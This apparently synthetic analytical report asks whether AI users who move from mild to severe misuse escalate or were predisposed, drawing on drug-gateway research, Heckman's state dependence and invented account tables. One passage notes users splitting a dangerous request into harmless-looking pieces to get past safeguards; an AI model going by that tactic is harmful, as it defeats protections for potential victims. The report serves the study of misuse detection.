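# Escalation or selection: interpreting AI users who move from mild to severe misuse

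## Two explanations for moving from mild to severe behaviour

Some people who misuse AI services break minor rules first and serious ones later. When a company's records show this pattern, there are two possible explanations. One is *escalation*, in which the milder misuse made the person more likely to go on to severe misuse. The other is *selection*, in which both kinds of misuse came from what the person was already like, and neither affected the other. Drug researchers have debated these explanations since the 1970s, and criminologists and economists have their own versions of the debate. Most of the tools for thinking about AI accounts come from these older fields.

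In an invented example, a user opens an account in January, and within weeks the provider's automated system flags a request for twenty fake restaurant reviews. In March the system flags two messages that imitate a bank's customer service. In May the user asks how to hide a password-stealing program from antivirus software, and in June a human reviewer concludes that the user is trying to build ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A *flag* is a record that an automated system or a reviewer judged some activity to break the rules, and that judgment can be wrong. A *severity scale* is a provider's or researcher's ranking of violations, on which these flags might score 1, 2, 4 and 5.

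On the escalation reading, the fake reviews made the user more likely to attempt ransomware, perhaps because they earned money or because nothing bad happened and the user grew bolder. On the selection reading, the user arrived in January already willing to defraud people and started with the fraud that took the least skill. Everything in the record fits both readings. They differ on what the user would have done in June without the fake reviews, which the record doesn't show.

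### Kandel's stages and the word "gateway"

People believed that one drug leads to another before there was any good evidence for it. In the 1930s, this belief took the form of the stepping-stone theory, according to which marijuana use inevitably leads to heroin addiction. Witnesses before the US Congress were still using the theory in the 1950s to argue for stricter marijuana laws, according to *The Gateway Theory of Drug Use*, a textbook supplement from Oxford University Press.

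The modern debate starts with Denise Kandel, a researcher at Columbia University. For *Stages in Adolescent Involvement in Drug Use* (1975), Kandel surveyed 5,468 high school students in New York State twice, five to six months apart, and followed a second group of 985 seniors into the year after graduation. She arranged drugs on a Guttman scale, an ordering in which anyone who has reached one step has also reached every step below it. The students' answers fitted this scale closely. Kandel divided it into four stages: beer or wine, then cigarettes or hard liquor, then marijuana, then other illicit drugs.

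Because she had surveyed the same students twice, she could also track how their drug use changed. Of those who both smoked and drank, 27 percent went on to marijuana between the two surveys, against 2 percent of those who had used no legal drug. Of the marijuana users, 26 percent went on to drugs such as LSD, amphetamines or heroin, against 4 percent of those who had used only legal drugs. For students who used fewer legal drugs, the rate of moving on to marijuana fell between 2 and 27 percent. It was 4 percent for those currently drinking beer or wine and nothing stronger, and 16 percent for those who only smoked cigarettes. One would expect this gradient if legal drugs push people towards marijuana, but also if the teenagers most inclined to use drugs were already using more of the legal ones.

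Kandel called legal drugs "necessary intermediates between nonuse and marihuana", but she also wrote that a drug "does not invariably lead to other drugs higher up in the sequence" and that the stages were "probably culturally determined". In a companion paper, *Sequence and stages in patterns of adolescent drug use* (1975), she and Faust warned readers not to infer that the pharmacology of one drug leads to the next. Lynskey and Agrawal (2018), in *Denise Kandel’s classic work on the gateway sequence of drug acquisition*, trace how this caution faded. By 1984 Yamaguchi and Kandel were arguing that preventing early use of legal drugs would reduce marijuana use, and that preventing early marijuana use would reduce the use of other illicit drugs. These are causal claims because they predict the result of an intervention. Later, after experiments on mice, Kandel redefined a gateway drug as one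 that lowers the threshold for addiction to others.

The causal reading is now the common one. Nkansah-Amankra and Minelli (2016), in *“Gateway hypothesis” and early drug use*, introduce the theory as the idea that early experimentation "escalates" to more addictive drugs. From here on, this report uses "gateway hypothesis" in that causal sense.

### Order, association and cause

In 2002 Kandel and Jessor distinguished three claims that the word "gateway" had been used to cover: that people usually use drugs in a certain order, that using one drug predicts using the next, and that using one drug causes people to use the next. People conflate the same claims when they argue about AI misuse, but the first two can be true even if the third is false.

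The usual order of two behaviours describes only the people who do both. If the first behaviour is common enough, almost everyone will have done it, whether or not they go on to the second. Nearly everyone who has written ransomware wrote an ordinary email first, but nearly everyone else has written one too. In Kandel's sample, 82 percent of students had used a legal drug, so about four in five marijuana users would have used one even if legal drugs had no connection with marijuana.

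An association is a difference in later behaviour between people who took the first step and people who did not. Kandel's figures, 27 percent against 2 percent, show a large association. An AI provider would see the equivalent if accounts flagged for fake reviews later received ransomware flags more often than other accounts did. The provider could use that fact, for instance to decide which accounts a reviewer should look at first, without knowing why it holds.

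The causal claim needs more evidence. Oxford University Press reports that Kandel and Jessor themselves concluded that it lacked scientific support. Sixteen years later, Lynskey and Agrawal judged that researchers had still not ruled out a causal effect, but that any such effect was far smaller than people usually assume. They also cite a simulation by Morral and colleagues that reproduced the familiar sequence without any gateway effect.

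Even the order in which people start using drugs depends on where they live. Lynskey and Agrawal describe a comparison of 17 countries by Degenhardt and colleagues. In places where few people use cannabis, such as Japan and Nigeria, users of other illicit drugs did not seem to need cannabis first. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each drug prepares the user for the next, and fits much better with the idea that people take whichever drugs they can get.

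### Common liability, and the boys who went in the other order

The main rival to the gateway hypothesis is the common-liability model. A *common liability* is an underlying disposition that raises a person's chance of using any drug. Vanyukov, Tarter and colleagues (2012) reviewed the evidence on both sides in *Common liability to addiction and "gateway hypothesis"* and firmly favoured this model. They described the order in which people start drugs as "variable and opportunistic", and argued that shared causes, partly genetic, explain why the risks for different drugs are correlated.

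On this view, the usual order comes from *opportunity*, meaning when a person is first able to do something. Most teenagers can get beer years before anyone offers them cocaine. Similarly, a new user of an AI service can ask for a fake review in the first minute, while building ransomware takes some skill and a lot of persistence. In AI misuse, a common liability would be a general willingness to deceive or harm people, and the easier acts would come first because people can do them sooner.

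If opportunity determines the order in which people try drugs, people with unusual opportunities should try them in an unusual order. Tarter, Vanyukov and colleagues (2006) looked for such people in *Predictors of Marijuana Use in Adolescents Before and After Licit Drug Use*. They recruited 224 boys aged 10 to 12 through their fathers, 95 of whom had a disorder involving illicit drugs. They interviewed the boys again at intervals up to age 22. Ninety-nine boys used only alcohol or tobacco, and 97 followed the usual gateway sequence, using alcohol or tobacco before marijuana. The remaining 28, or 22.4 percent of the marijuana users, used marijuana first.

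The team compared the groups on 35 measures of personality, family, friends, school and neighbourhood. Only three differed between the marijuana-first boys and those who followed the usual order. The marijuana-first boys lived in more run-down neighbourhoods, encountered more drugs there, and had more neglectful parents. All three differences were small and concerned the boys' surroundings. The boys who moved on to marijuana were somewhat more delinquent, had somewhat more deviant friends and were somewhat less involved in school than those who stayed with legal drugs, which is roughly what we would expect if a common liability were at work.

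The order also made no clear difference to whether the boys developed a disorder. Among those who followed the usual order, 53 percent developed an alcohol disorder and 43 percent a marijuana disorder. Among those who used marijuana first, the figures were 37 percent and 50 percent.

These findings have several limits. The study counted a boy as using a drug only if he had taken it in the past month and ranked it among his three favourites. A boy who tried beer at eleven, disliked it, and became a regular marijuana smoker at fifteen would count as marijuana-first. The 22.4 percent may therefore include boys who had tried a legal drug before marijuana, and it does not directly contradict Kandel, who had counted any use at all. The sample was all male and deliberately high-risk. The smaller group had 28 boys, so by a rough calculation the margin of error on the differences in disorder rates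 is about twenty percentage points either way, and there could still be a real difference. At the time of writing, 85 boys had not yet turned 22 and another 32 had dropped out, so their later behaviour was unknown. Statisticians call this *censoring*. It is common in AI records because users abandon accounts and providers ban them.

Tarter and colleagues concluded that their results support the common-liability model. The results do count against a fixed sequence that everyone must follow, but they are weaker evidence about escalation. All the boys in the comparison of sequences had used both kinds of drug, so it could only test whether the order mattered among boys who had done so. Drinking might still have raised some boys' chances of trying marijuana, and those boys would be among the 97 who followed the usual order. Drinking could have this effect without being necessary for marijuana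 use, just as smoking causes lung cancer although some people with lung cancer never smoked.

### What would have happened otherwise

Escalation is therefore best defined by comparing a user's chance of later severe misuse if the mild misuse happens, *p₁*, with the same user's chance if it does not, *p₀*. Escalation means that *p₁* is higher than *p₀*. Under pure selection, the two are equal for every user, but users with a high *p₀* are more likely to commit mild misuse.

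No record contains both numbers for one person. What a provider can calculate is the gap between two groups of users, and that gap is a sum:

*observed gap = (average p₁ − average p₀, among mild misusers) + (average p₀ among mild misusers − average p₀ among everyone else)*

Users with a mild violation may be more likely to commit a severe one later because the mild misuse led them to it (escalation) or because they were already more likely to do so (selection). Suppose, with invented figures, that 5 percent of users with a mild violation later commit a severe one, against 1 percent of users without, a gap of 4 percentage points. If the mild misusers would have had a 4 percent rate without the mild violation, escalation accounts for 1 point of the gap and selection for 3. If they would have had a 1 percent rate, escalation accounts for all 4 points. The provider can observe the 5 and 1 percent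 rates, but not the rate the mild misusers would have had without the mild violation, which it needs to separate escalation from selection.

The phrase "had not happened" in this question is also ambiguous. The user might have asked for fake reviews and been refused, or might never have thought of asking, and the user's later behaviour could differ between the two cases. A provider choosing how to respond to misuse mostly cares about the case with the refusal.

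Statisticians studying accidents, and later economists studying work and unemployment, met the same problem. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed again, either because unemployment damages their prospects or because some of them had poor prospects to begin with. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, supplied the standard terms for these explanations. *State dependence* is an effect of past behaviour on the same person's present behaviour, which Heckman defines by comparison with "an otherwise identical individual" who lacks the past experience and would behave differently. *Heterogeneity* means differences between people that exist before the behaviour is observed. Researchers who don't account for heterogeneity can mistake it for an effect of the past, which Heckman calls *spurious state dependence*.

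Heckman explains the difference with urns of coloured balls, where drawing a red ball stands for misuse. Suppose half the population have urns with 10 red balls in 100, and the other half have urns with 50 red in 100. Everyone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. Of those who drew red the first time, 43 percent draw red the second time, compared with 24 percent of those who drew black. The percentages differ only because people who drew red first are more likely to have an urn with 50 red balls. In a second population, everyone has an identical urn with 51 red balls and 119 black. After the first draw, each person puts the ball back and adds 40 more of the same colour. The first draw now changes the chances of drawing red on the second, but the percentages are again 43 and 24. Researchers who see only two draws per person cannot tell these populations apart, however many people they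 observe. Heckman credits Bates and Neyman, who worked on accident-proneness in the 1950s, with showing that researchers need the event histories of individuals.

Another of Heckman's urns, also relevant to AI accounts, has contents that change over time for reasons unrelated to what the person draws. The user in the invented account might have lost a job in April, or met people offline who wanted ransomware. Severity would then rise within a single account because the person changed, and writing the fake reviews would have played no part. Comparing users by what they were like when they signed up would miss this change.

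Criminologists use the same two terms to explain repeat offending. In *Population Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, Nagin and Paternoster (2000) describe heterogeneity as a lasting trait, such as poor self-control, that forms early in life and affects behaviour in many ways. They describe state dependence as a process in which committing crime weakens a person's restraints and strengthens the incentives to offend again.

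People can differ from the start and also be changed by what they do, so both explanations can be true at once. Mancino, Navarro and Rivers found evidence of both in a study of serious juvenile offenders, *Separating state dependence, experience, and heterogeneity in a model of youth crime*. Heckman also found both in married women's employment, and estimates that accounted poorly for differences between the women greatly exaggerated the effect of past work. Kandel came to a similar position on drugs. In a 2015 paper with Eric Kandel, she proposed that common factors explain drug use in general, while specific factors explain which drugs young people use and in what order. For AI misuse, too, the useful question is probably how much each explanation contributes, and to which kinds of misuse.

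### What a provider can see

An AI provider has some of the information needed to answer that question: the messages, the flags and their severity, the age of the account, and its own *enforcement*, meaning the warnings, restrictions and bans it has issued. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that scan content and behaviour, followed by trained staff who read a flagged exchange together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. OpenAI says it needs the human review because automated systems can detect signs of concern without fully capturing intent.

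The selection explanation is about the user's intent and disposition, which a provider can only infer. The provider also does not know what the user did before opening the account, or whether the fake reviews made any money. Its detection and bans determine which acts are recorded and when the record ends.

A move from mild to severe behaviour can also happen over very different lengths of time. Within one conversation, a user may start with harmless questions and ask a dangerous one twenty minutes later. Often the user wanted the last answer from the start and split the request into pieces to get past the safeguards, so the mild questions are parts of the severe act rather than earlier misuse that might have caused it. Escalation and selection become competing explanations over weeks and months of account use, when a person has had time to learn something, gain something or change.

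Tracking a user across conversations takes deliberate effort. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes cases in which one conversation contains subtle signs of harmful intent and a later one contains requests that look benign without that context. OpenAI addresses this with a "safety summary", a short factual note that carries the earlier context forward for a limited time. In its internal tests across several conversations, the share of safe responses in cases of possible harm to others improved by 52 percent. These tests measure how well the model responds to a pattern of behaviour and don't show why the pattern formed.

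The record is weakest for the longest stretch, which covers everything one person does across several accounts and services. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described one such case to the Canadian government after an attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. An automated system had detected the perpetrator's ChatGPT account, and human reviewers had examined it. OpenAI had banned the account in June 2025 but had not told the police, because the reviewers did not find credible and imminent planning. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered the perpetrator's second account only after the perpetrator's name became public. Until then, the two accounts looked like they belonged to two people. A banned user can also move to another company's service, or run a freely downloadable model at home, where no provider keeps a record.

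## How selection alone produces an apparent progression

Most people will grant that selection explains part of the gap between users and nonusers, but it is harder to believe that it could explain all of a very large gap. Among the students Kandel studied, those who smoked and drank were more than ten times as likely to move on to marijuana as those who had used no legal drug. Vaping researchers have found a gap of almost the same size. According to *The "Gateway" hypothesis*, a commentary on e-cigarettes, 27.5 percent of the young people in one study who vaped but had never smoked had smoked at least one cigarette by the following year, compared with 2.4 percent of those who had never vaped.

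The argument that marijuana is a gateway to harder drugs rests on a gap of this kind and two other facts. Marijuana users are many times more likely than nonusers to start drugs such as cocaine and heroin. Almost everyone who has used both kinds used marijuana first, and the more often people use marijuana, the more likely they are to go on to hard drugs. *Using Marijuana May Not Raise the Risk of Using Harder Drugs* (2003), a brief from the American research institute RAND, sets out this evidence and describes how three researchers reproduced all three patterns in a simulated population in which marijuana had no effect on hard-drug use.

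### A population with no gateway effect

Morral, McCaffrey and Paddock published the simulation in *Reassessing the Marijuana Gateway Effect* (2002). They fitted it to the answers of 58,846 US residents aged 12 to 25 in national household surveys between 1982 and 1994. Those surveys asked people when they first had the chance to use each drug, as well as when they first used it. Later surveys dropped the question about first chances, which is presumably why the data stop in 1994.

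Each simulated person starts with a *propensity*, a single number for how inclined they are to use drugs of any kind. Propensity is normally distributed, so most people are near the middle and a few are at the extremes. Each person first gets the opportunity to use marijuana at one age and hard drugs at another. The marijuana opportunity usually comes earlier, and people with a high propensity tend to get their opportunities sooner. Once a person has the opportunity, whether they use the drug is random, but a higher propensity makes use more likely.

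The simulation handles hard drugs in the same way and ignores marijuana when it does so. Take two simulated people with the same propensity, one of whom smokes marijuana every week while the other has never touched it. They have the same chance of starting cocaine. With *θ* for propensity, *H* for starting hard drugs and *M* for having used marijuana, the assumption is

*P(H | θ, M) = P(H | θ, no M)*

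Survey researchers can't check this equation directly because they don't observe *θ*. They can only compare *P(H | M)* with *P(H | no M)*, the rates among all marijuana users and all nonusers. Each rate averages over people with different propensities, which are higher on average among marijuana users. The two rates therefore differ even though marijuana has no effect. Morral and colleagues had set the escalation part to zero in the sum that splits an observed gap into escalation and selection.

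### How well the simulation matched the surveys

In the survey data, marijuana users were 24 times as likely as nonusers to start hard drugs. In the simulation they were 157 times as likely, so selection was easily strong enough to produce the gap, but the simulation greatly overestimated it. This is partly because the ratio's denominator, the rate of hard-drug use among people who have never used marijuana, is very small. A few more hard-drug users in that group would greatly reduce the ratio. Real populations probably include some whose behavior a single propensity doesn't capture, such as a person who hates smoking but will take a pill at a party.

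The overshoot doesn't support the gateway hypothesis, because adding a gateway effect to the simulation as it stands would push the ratio even higher than 157. It doesn't refute the hypothesis either, since a simulation with a weaker effect of propensity and a moderate gateway effect might come closer to 24. The clinician Andrew Byrne overlooked this possibility in an enthusiastic review of the simulation, *No evidence for cannabis 'gateway' causation of hard drug use* (2002). Byrne argued that if a gateway effect existed, some equal and opposite effect would have to be holding down the number of hard-drug users. That would follow only if we already knew how strongly propensity affects drug use. Morral and colleagues estimated its strength from the surveys while assuming no gateway effect, and the estimate could have been lower if the model had included one.

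The simulation did better on the order of first use. RAND reports that 1.6 percent of adolescents in the surveys had tried hard drugs before marijuana, compared with 1.1 percent in the simulation. The ages at which adolescents first have the opportunity to use each drug explain much of this order. A teenager who accepts any drug, and is offered marijuana at 15 and cocaine at 19, will use marijuana first and seem to have progressed from one to the other.

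The simulation also closely matched the real link between how often people used marijuana and whether they started hard drugs. Selection could produce this link because teenagers choose how often they use marijuana. Someone who smokes every week is probably more inclined towards drugs in general than someone who smoked once, so frequency of use can serve as a rough measure of propensity. The link sounds more causal than the other facts because doctors treat a response that rises with the dose as a reason to suspect a cause.

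### What the result leaves open

Morral and colleagues wrote that marijuana may have gateway effects, but that such effects aren't needed to explain the facts people usually cite. *The "Gateway" hypothesis* describes the marijuana gateway as "no longer accepted", which goes well beyond what the simulation can support.

The journal printed comments from other researchers alongside the paper, and Byrne summarises them, not very sympathetically. Lynskey thought the results were inconsistent with some other findings, but also pointed to a genetic influence on drug use that might explain them. Anthony compared the problem to chickenpox and shingles. Byrne calls this a weak analogy because drug use has no single cause like a virus, but it does show that a later stage can depend on an earlier one even when both have the same cause. One virus causes both illnesses, but nobody gets shingles without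 an earlier infection, so preventing the first infection prevents shingles too. In their reply, Morral and colleagues said they were sceptical that anyone would find a definitive test.

The easiest assumption to challenge in the simulation is that using marijuana does not bring forward a person's first chance to use hard drugs. In reality it might, for example if the person who sells the marijuana also sells cocaine. A teenager who was offered cocaine this way would report an early opportunity in the survey, but in the simulation, early opportunities come only from propensity or luck. The surveys recorded when opportunities came but not what caused them, so there could be an undetected gateway effect of this kind in the data.

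### Places and generations with different opportunities

Comparisons between countries give separate evidence that availability matters. Degenhardt, Dierker and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the drug use "gateway" theory using cross-national data*, the 17-country comparison that Lynskey and Agrawal cite, found that both the order of drug use and the strength of the association between early and later drugs varied between countries. The strength varied partly with how widely the early drugs were used. Cannabis has the same chemistry everywhere, so if its effect on the brain produced the association, we would not expect the strength to vary much with how many other people in the country use it. Degenhardt and colleagues concluded that the gateway pattern at least partly reflects common causes that the surveys did not measure.

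In Japan, more people had used other illicit drugs than had used cannabis, and users of those drugs did not seem to need to use cannabis first, according to the study quoted in Drug Policy Facts' *Evaluating Gateway Theory Using Cross-National Data*.

The first drug has also changed between generations within Japan. In *Revisiting the Gateway Drug Hypothesis for Cannabis*, Masataka, Katayama and colleagues (2025) discuss a Ministry of Justice report on people imprisoned for stimulant offences. The most common first drug was cannabis among those under 30 (42.6 percent), organic solvents among those aged 30 to 49, and methamphetamine itself among those 50 and over. All three groups had ended up committing the same type of offence. Japan's health ministry later drew on this report when it presented the gateway hypothesis to an expert panel. Masataka and colleagues fairly object that the discussion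 concentrated on the youngest group and largely disregarded the older ones. The figures are rough, since they leave out alcohol and tobacco and describe only prisoners.

The new survey in the same paper is much less useful. Masataka and colleagues recruited 3,900 cannabis users through the online channels of Green Zone Japan, a group that campaigns for medical cannabis. Among those who had not used methamphetamine before cannabis, the odds of using it afterwards were 0.08, or about one person in fourteen. The paper presents this as evidence against a gateway, but it gives no comparable figure for people who never used cannabis, so the reader can't tell whether one in fourteen is high or low.

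### Why statistical control often fails

The obvious way to account for selection is to compare people with the same propensity to use drugs. Researchers estimate this propensity by asking about family, friends, school, personality and so on, and adjust for the answers. If marijuana users are still more likely to start hard drugs after the adjustment, the remaining difference is not necessarily a gateway effect.

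Morral and colleagues tested this reasoning on their simulated population, where they knew everyone's true propensity and knew that the gateway effect was zero. They supposed that a researcher had a measure of propensity with a *reliability* of 0.99, meaning that 99% of the variation in people's scores came from real differences between them and the rest from measurement error. A good personality questionnaire might have a reliability of 0.8 or 0.9, so 0.99 is better than any researcher could hope for. After adjustment for this measure, the odds of using hard drugs still appeared twice as high for marijuana users as for non-users, when the correct result was no difference.

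A 1 percent error can produce a doubling because controlling for a score with a reliability of 0.99 removes less of the variation in propensity than it appears to. Among people with the same score, true propensity still has a standard deviation one-tenth as large as in the whole population. Within that remaining range, marijuana users tend to have slightly higher propensities than nonusers. In the simulation, the chance of using hard drugs rises very steeply with propensity, so a slight difference is enough to have this large an effect.

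The result sets a demanding standard for observational studies. Suppose a study adjusts for twenty background variables and finds that marijuana users have twice the odds of moving on. Selection alone could produce that difference even if the researchers had measured propensity far better than they did. This doesn't prove that selection explains the difference, and tenfold odds would be harder to attribute to selection than doubled odds. Better statistical methods help with only part of the problem. *Logistic regression is not enough* (Foxon and Niaura, 2026) uses the supposed gateway from e-cigarettes to smoking to argue for more flexible models than the standard regression. A flexible model can capture a complicated relationship between the measured variables and smoking, but it can't adjust for the part of a person's propensity that nobody measured.

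Another approach is to infer the hidden differences from people's behaviour. Melberg, Bretteville-Jensen and Jones (2007), in *Is cannabis a gateway to hard drugs?*, tried this with questionnaires from 1,984 people aged 21 to 26 in Oslo. They kept only the respondents who had tried cannabis, about 40 percent, because people who never try it may differ from those who do in too many ways. They asked whether people became more likely to start amphetamine, cocaine or heroin in the four years after they first used cannabis. To help separate the decision to start cannabis from the decision to start a harder drug, they added street prices from interviews with people who inject drugs. Their statistical model sorted respondents into hidden groups and allowed cannabis to have a different effect in each.

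The model split people into two groups. In the larger group of 617, cannabis made little difference to the chance of starting hard drugs. In the smaller group of 194, whom Melberg and colleagues call "troubled youths", recent cannabis use nearly doubled that chance, adding about 2.6 percentage points. The troubled youths had first used cannabis at an average age of 15.6, compared with 18.9 in the larger group, and reported more childhood problems with parents, friends, school and the police.

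Allowing for hidden differences made the effect negligible for about three-quarters of the sample but left a sizeable effect for the rest. That may be real escalation in a vulnerable minority. But the model assumes that everyone in a group has the same hidden disposition, which seems unlikely for 194 troubled young people. If some were more inclined towards drugs than others, they would tend to start both cannabis and hard drugs earlier, and selection would again look like escalation within the group. Melberg and colleagues tried dividing the sample into three groups, but the results became unstable. I think their result is a reason to expect escalation to vary between people, but fairly weak evidence of its size.

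### From teenagers to AI accounts

To apply the simulation to an AI service, we need equivalents of propensity and opportunity. The equivalent of propensity would be a common liability to misuse, together with lasting motives such as a need for money.

Opportunity is less straightforward, because a new user can type any request but may lack the ability to turn it into a severe act. For ransomware, the user has to know what to ask for, recognise when the code is wrong, get it onto someone else's computer and arrange to collect the money. The user may also need tools that run code, or a more capable model than the one first available to them. An account could show fake reviews in January and ransomware in June because the user could not manage ransomware until June.

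A new opportunity can also reach all users of an AI service at once. When a provider releases a model that can do most of the technical work of a ransomware attack, users who were always willing to attempt one can all begin in the same week. Many will have earlier, milder violations on their accounts. A reviewer who reads these accounts one at a time will see user after user move up the severity scale, even though only the model changed.

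The comparison with drugs is weak in several places. Drug researchers had evidence from families and genetics for a general disposition to use drugs, but nobody has comparable evidence for a general disposition to misuse AI, and it is not obvious that one exists. A restaurant owner who fakes reviews and a man who writes threats to his former wife may have little in common. A shared disposition is more believable within one kind of misuse, such as fraud, than across all the kinds a provider prohibits.

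Providers also lack the survey question that made the simulation possible. Morral and colleagues knew when people said they first had a chance to use each drug, but an account record contains only what the user asked for. A user who never asked about ransomware may have been unable, unwilling or uninterested. AI users also create more of their own opportunities than teenagers do. Someone who learns which phrasings get past a refusal in order to produce fake reviews may later be able to use them for malware. That would be escalation, because the mild misuse would have created the opportunity for the severe misuse.

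### An example with 100,000 users

A much simpler model than Morral's, with invented numbers, can show how large an apparent effect selection can produce. Suppose a service has 100,000 users, of whom 2 percent have a high liability to misuse and the rest have a low one. In any month, a high-liability user has a 30 percent chance of mild misuse and a 5 percent chance of severe misuse. For a low-liability user, the chances are 1 percent and 0.01 percent. Within each type, all instances of misuse are independent, so mild misuse this month doesn't change a user's chance of severe misuse next month. Suppose also that the provider detects every violation and bans nobody.

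In the first month, 600 of the 2,000 high-liability users commit mild misuse, as do 980 of the 98,000 low-liability users. The provider can't see which type anyone is. It sees only 1,580 users with a mild violation and 98,420 without one, and it observes both groups in the second month.

| First month | High-liability users | Low-liability users | All users | Severe misuse in second month | Rate |
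|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild misuse | 600 | 980 | 1,580 | 30.1 | 1.9% |
| No mild misuse | 1,400 | 97,020 | 98,420 | 79.7 | 0.08% |

Users with a mild violation are about 23.5 times as likely as those without one to commit severe misuse the next month, even though the mild violation had no effect on anyone's later behavior. The ratio is that high because high-liability users make up 38 percent of those with a mild violation and 1.4 percent of those without. Its closeness to the 24 in the American drug surveys is a coincidence of the numbers chosen.

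The other signs of progression also appear. Suppose the provider records mild misuse over two months and severe misuse in the third. The rate of severe misuse is 0.06 percent for users with no mild misuse, 1.5 percent for those who committed it in one of the two months, and 4.7 percent for those who did so in both. If the provider follows the high-liability users until each has committed both kinds of misuse, 85 percent will have committed mild misuse first, 10 percent will have committed severe misuse first, and the rest will have started both in the same month. Every user in this example could have committed either kind from the first day. Mild misuse tends to come first because these users commit it more often, and staggered opportunities would make that order more consistent.

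The example also shows why an excellent risk score would not solve the problem. Suppose the provider could classify high- and low-liability users with 99 percent accuracy for each type. Among users labelled low, those with a mild violation would still be 3.8 times as likely to commit severe misuse the next month, because a few of them would be mislabelled high-liability users. Among users labelled high, the ratio would be 1.7. With 100,000 users, there would be too few cases among those labelled low to measure the difference, but it would be clear in a service with hundreds of millions of users. Real providers rely on account age, payment details and past messages, and have no reason to expect accuracy near 99 percent.

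### The same table with escalation

Now suppose that all 100,000 users are identical. Each has a 1.58 percent chance of mild misuse in the first month. A user who does not commit it has a 0.081 percent chance of severe misuse in the second month, and committing it raises that chance to 1.905 percent. Under this pure escalation, the provider would expect 1,580 users with a mild violation, 30.1 of whom go on to severe misuse, and 79.7 severe cases among everyone else. It would expect the same numbers under pure selection.

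Given the number of users, the provider's table contains only three independent facts: how many users committed mild misuse, and the rate of severe misuse in each of its two rows. The escalation model has one adjustable number for each fact, so it can fit any table of this kind perfectly. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the model is right.

A mixture of selection and escalation can also produce the same table. In one such mixture, the two types keep their rates of mild misuse, but mild misuse doubles any user's chance of severe misuse in the following month. Before doubling, that chance is 2.43 percent for high-liability users and 0.047 percent for low-liability users.

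As with Heckman's urns, data on more users would not help tell the versions apart. The provider would need a different kind of information, such as records of the same users over three or more periods. The versions do differ in how many severe cases there would be in the second month if the provider could prevent all the mild misuse in the first. There would still be about 110 under pure selection, but about 95 under the mixture and about 81 under pure escalation.

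## How mild misuse could cause severe misuse

The claim that mild misuse leads to severe misuse is hard to test without a proposed mechanism, because it predicts the same table as selection does, as the 100,000 invented users showed. If users escalate because their fake reviews earned them money, then users whose reviews earned nothing should escalate less often, even if they were equally willing to cheat. Pure selection predicts no difference in later behavior between two similar users who make the same request when luck alone decides which of them succeeds. Other mechanisms depend on other features of the mild misuse, such as how the model replied or whether the provider punished it.

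Nobody seems to have worked out a mechanism for AI misuse in much detail. Drug researchers have done so for nicotine and cocaine.

### Nicotine before cocaine

In *Molecular mechanism for a gateway drug* (2011), Levine, Kandel and colleagues gave mice nicotine in their drinking water for seven days, then injected them with cocaine once a day for four days while the nicotine continued. Nicotine made the increase in the mice's running after repeated cocaine doses 98 percent larger, and their preference for the chamber where they had received cocaine 78 percent stronger. When the order was reversed, a week of cocaine did not strengthen the mice's response to nicotine.

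*A Molecular Basis for Nicotine as a Gateway Drug* (Kandel and Kandel, 2014) explains how nicotine strengthens cocaine's effect on *FosB*, a gene involved in addiction. DNA winds around proteins, and an enzyme called histone deacetylase helps keep it tightly wound. Nicotine inhibits the enzyme, which loosens the winding, and cocaine then switches on *FosB* more strongly. Another chemical that inhibits the same enzyme also strengthened cocaine's effect on the gene. One day of nicotine was not enough, and the effect disappeared when 14 days passed between the nicotine and the cocaine.

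The researchers decided which mice got nicotine, so selection can't explain these results. They show that one drug can change an animal's response to another. But the gateway hypothesis also concerns whether a teenager who smokes becomes more likely to try cocaine. The mice didn't choose whether to take cocaine, and Oxford University Press points out that the team never tested whether nicotine made them more willing to start.

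Experiments on rats come closer, but their results are mixed. According to Ren and Lotfipour (2019), in *Nicotine Gateway Effects on Adolescent Substance Use*, young rats that received the equivalent of one or two cigarettes a day for four days later gave themselves more cocaine, methamphetamine and alcohol than other rats did. *Chronic Nicotine Exposure Initiated in Adolescence and Unpaired to Behavioral Context* reports that daily nicotine from adolescence did not make rats seek more sweetened alcohol, and cites an earlier finding that nicotine in adolescence alone did not change how much cocaine rats took as adults. Even the positive results come from rats that had cocaine within reach, whereas people have to find a dealer, pay and risk prison.

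The mouse results led Kandel and Kandel to look again at people. In a large national sample, 20.2 percent of cocaine users who had smoked before trying cocaine became dependent on it, compared with 6.3 percent of those who tried cocaine first and smoked later. That fits priming, but nobody assigned the order, and people who try cocaine before cigarettes are unusual. Among cocaine users who had never smoked more than 100 cigarettes, 10.2 percent became dependent. Priming doesn't explain why that is higher than the 6.3 percent for people who started smoking after cocaine.

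A fake restaurant review has no comparable chemical effect, so the mechanism doesn't carry over to AI misuse, but the way of testing it does. The mouse experiments varied the order, the dose and the gap in time, and a provider can look for the same patterns. If a lasting disposition explains everything, a mild violation from two years ago should predict severe misuse about as well as one from last week. If the effect of the mild misuse wears off, the recent violation should predict it better. The comparison isn't decisive, because a recent violation is also a better sign of a user's present circumstances, such as a lost job.

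### Learning what works, and profiting from it

A new user does not know what an AI service will do. Someone who asks for twenty fake reviews and gets them has learned that the service will write them, that nobody objected, and roughly how to describe such a job. The experience changes beginners most, since an experienced fraudster learns almost nothing from it.

If learning drives escalation, the later misuse should need similar skills to the earlier misuse. Practice with fake reviews might help someone write fraudulent emails, but it would not help much with stalking. Experienced users should also lose part of their advantage over newcomers when the provider replaces the model, because some of what they learned about the old model will no longer apply. The update would not change a user's disposition to defraud people.

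Honest use teaches many of the same things, which complicates the test. A student who spends the spring debugging homework with a chatbot probably learns more that would help with malware than the author of the fake reviews does. If the student later writes malware, that honest use will have helped make it possible. A provider would therefore need to compare mild misusers with equally heavy users who broke no rules.

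Records of ordinary use show that the way people use chatbots changes with experience, though not always in the same direction. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) compares the first and last quarters of users' histories with two chatbots. Users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot pursued about 10 to 30 percent fewer distinct purposes by the end, whereas less active users in WildChat, a collection of logged chatbot conversations, pursued more. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on 825,000 donated exchanges, users raised increasingly diverse topics. Some users will therefore make new kinds of requests over time whether or not they have misused a chatbot before, and a few of those requests will break rules.

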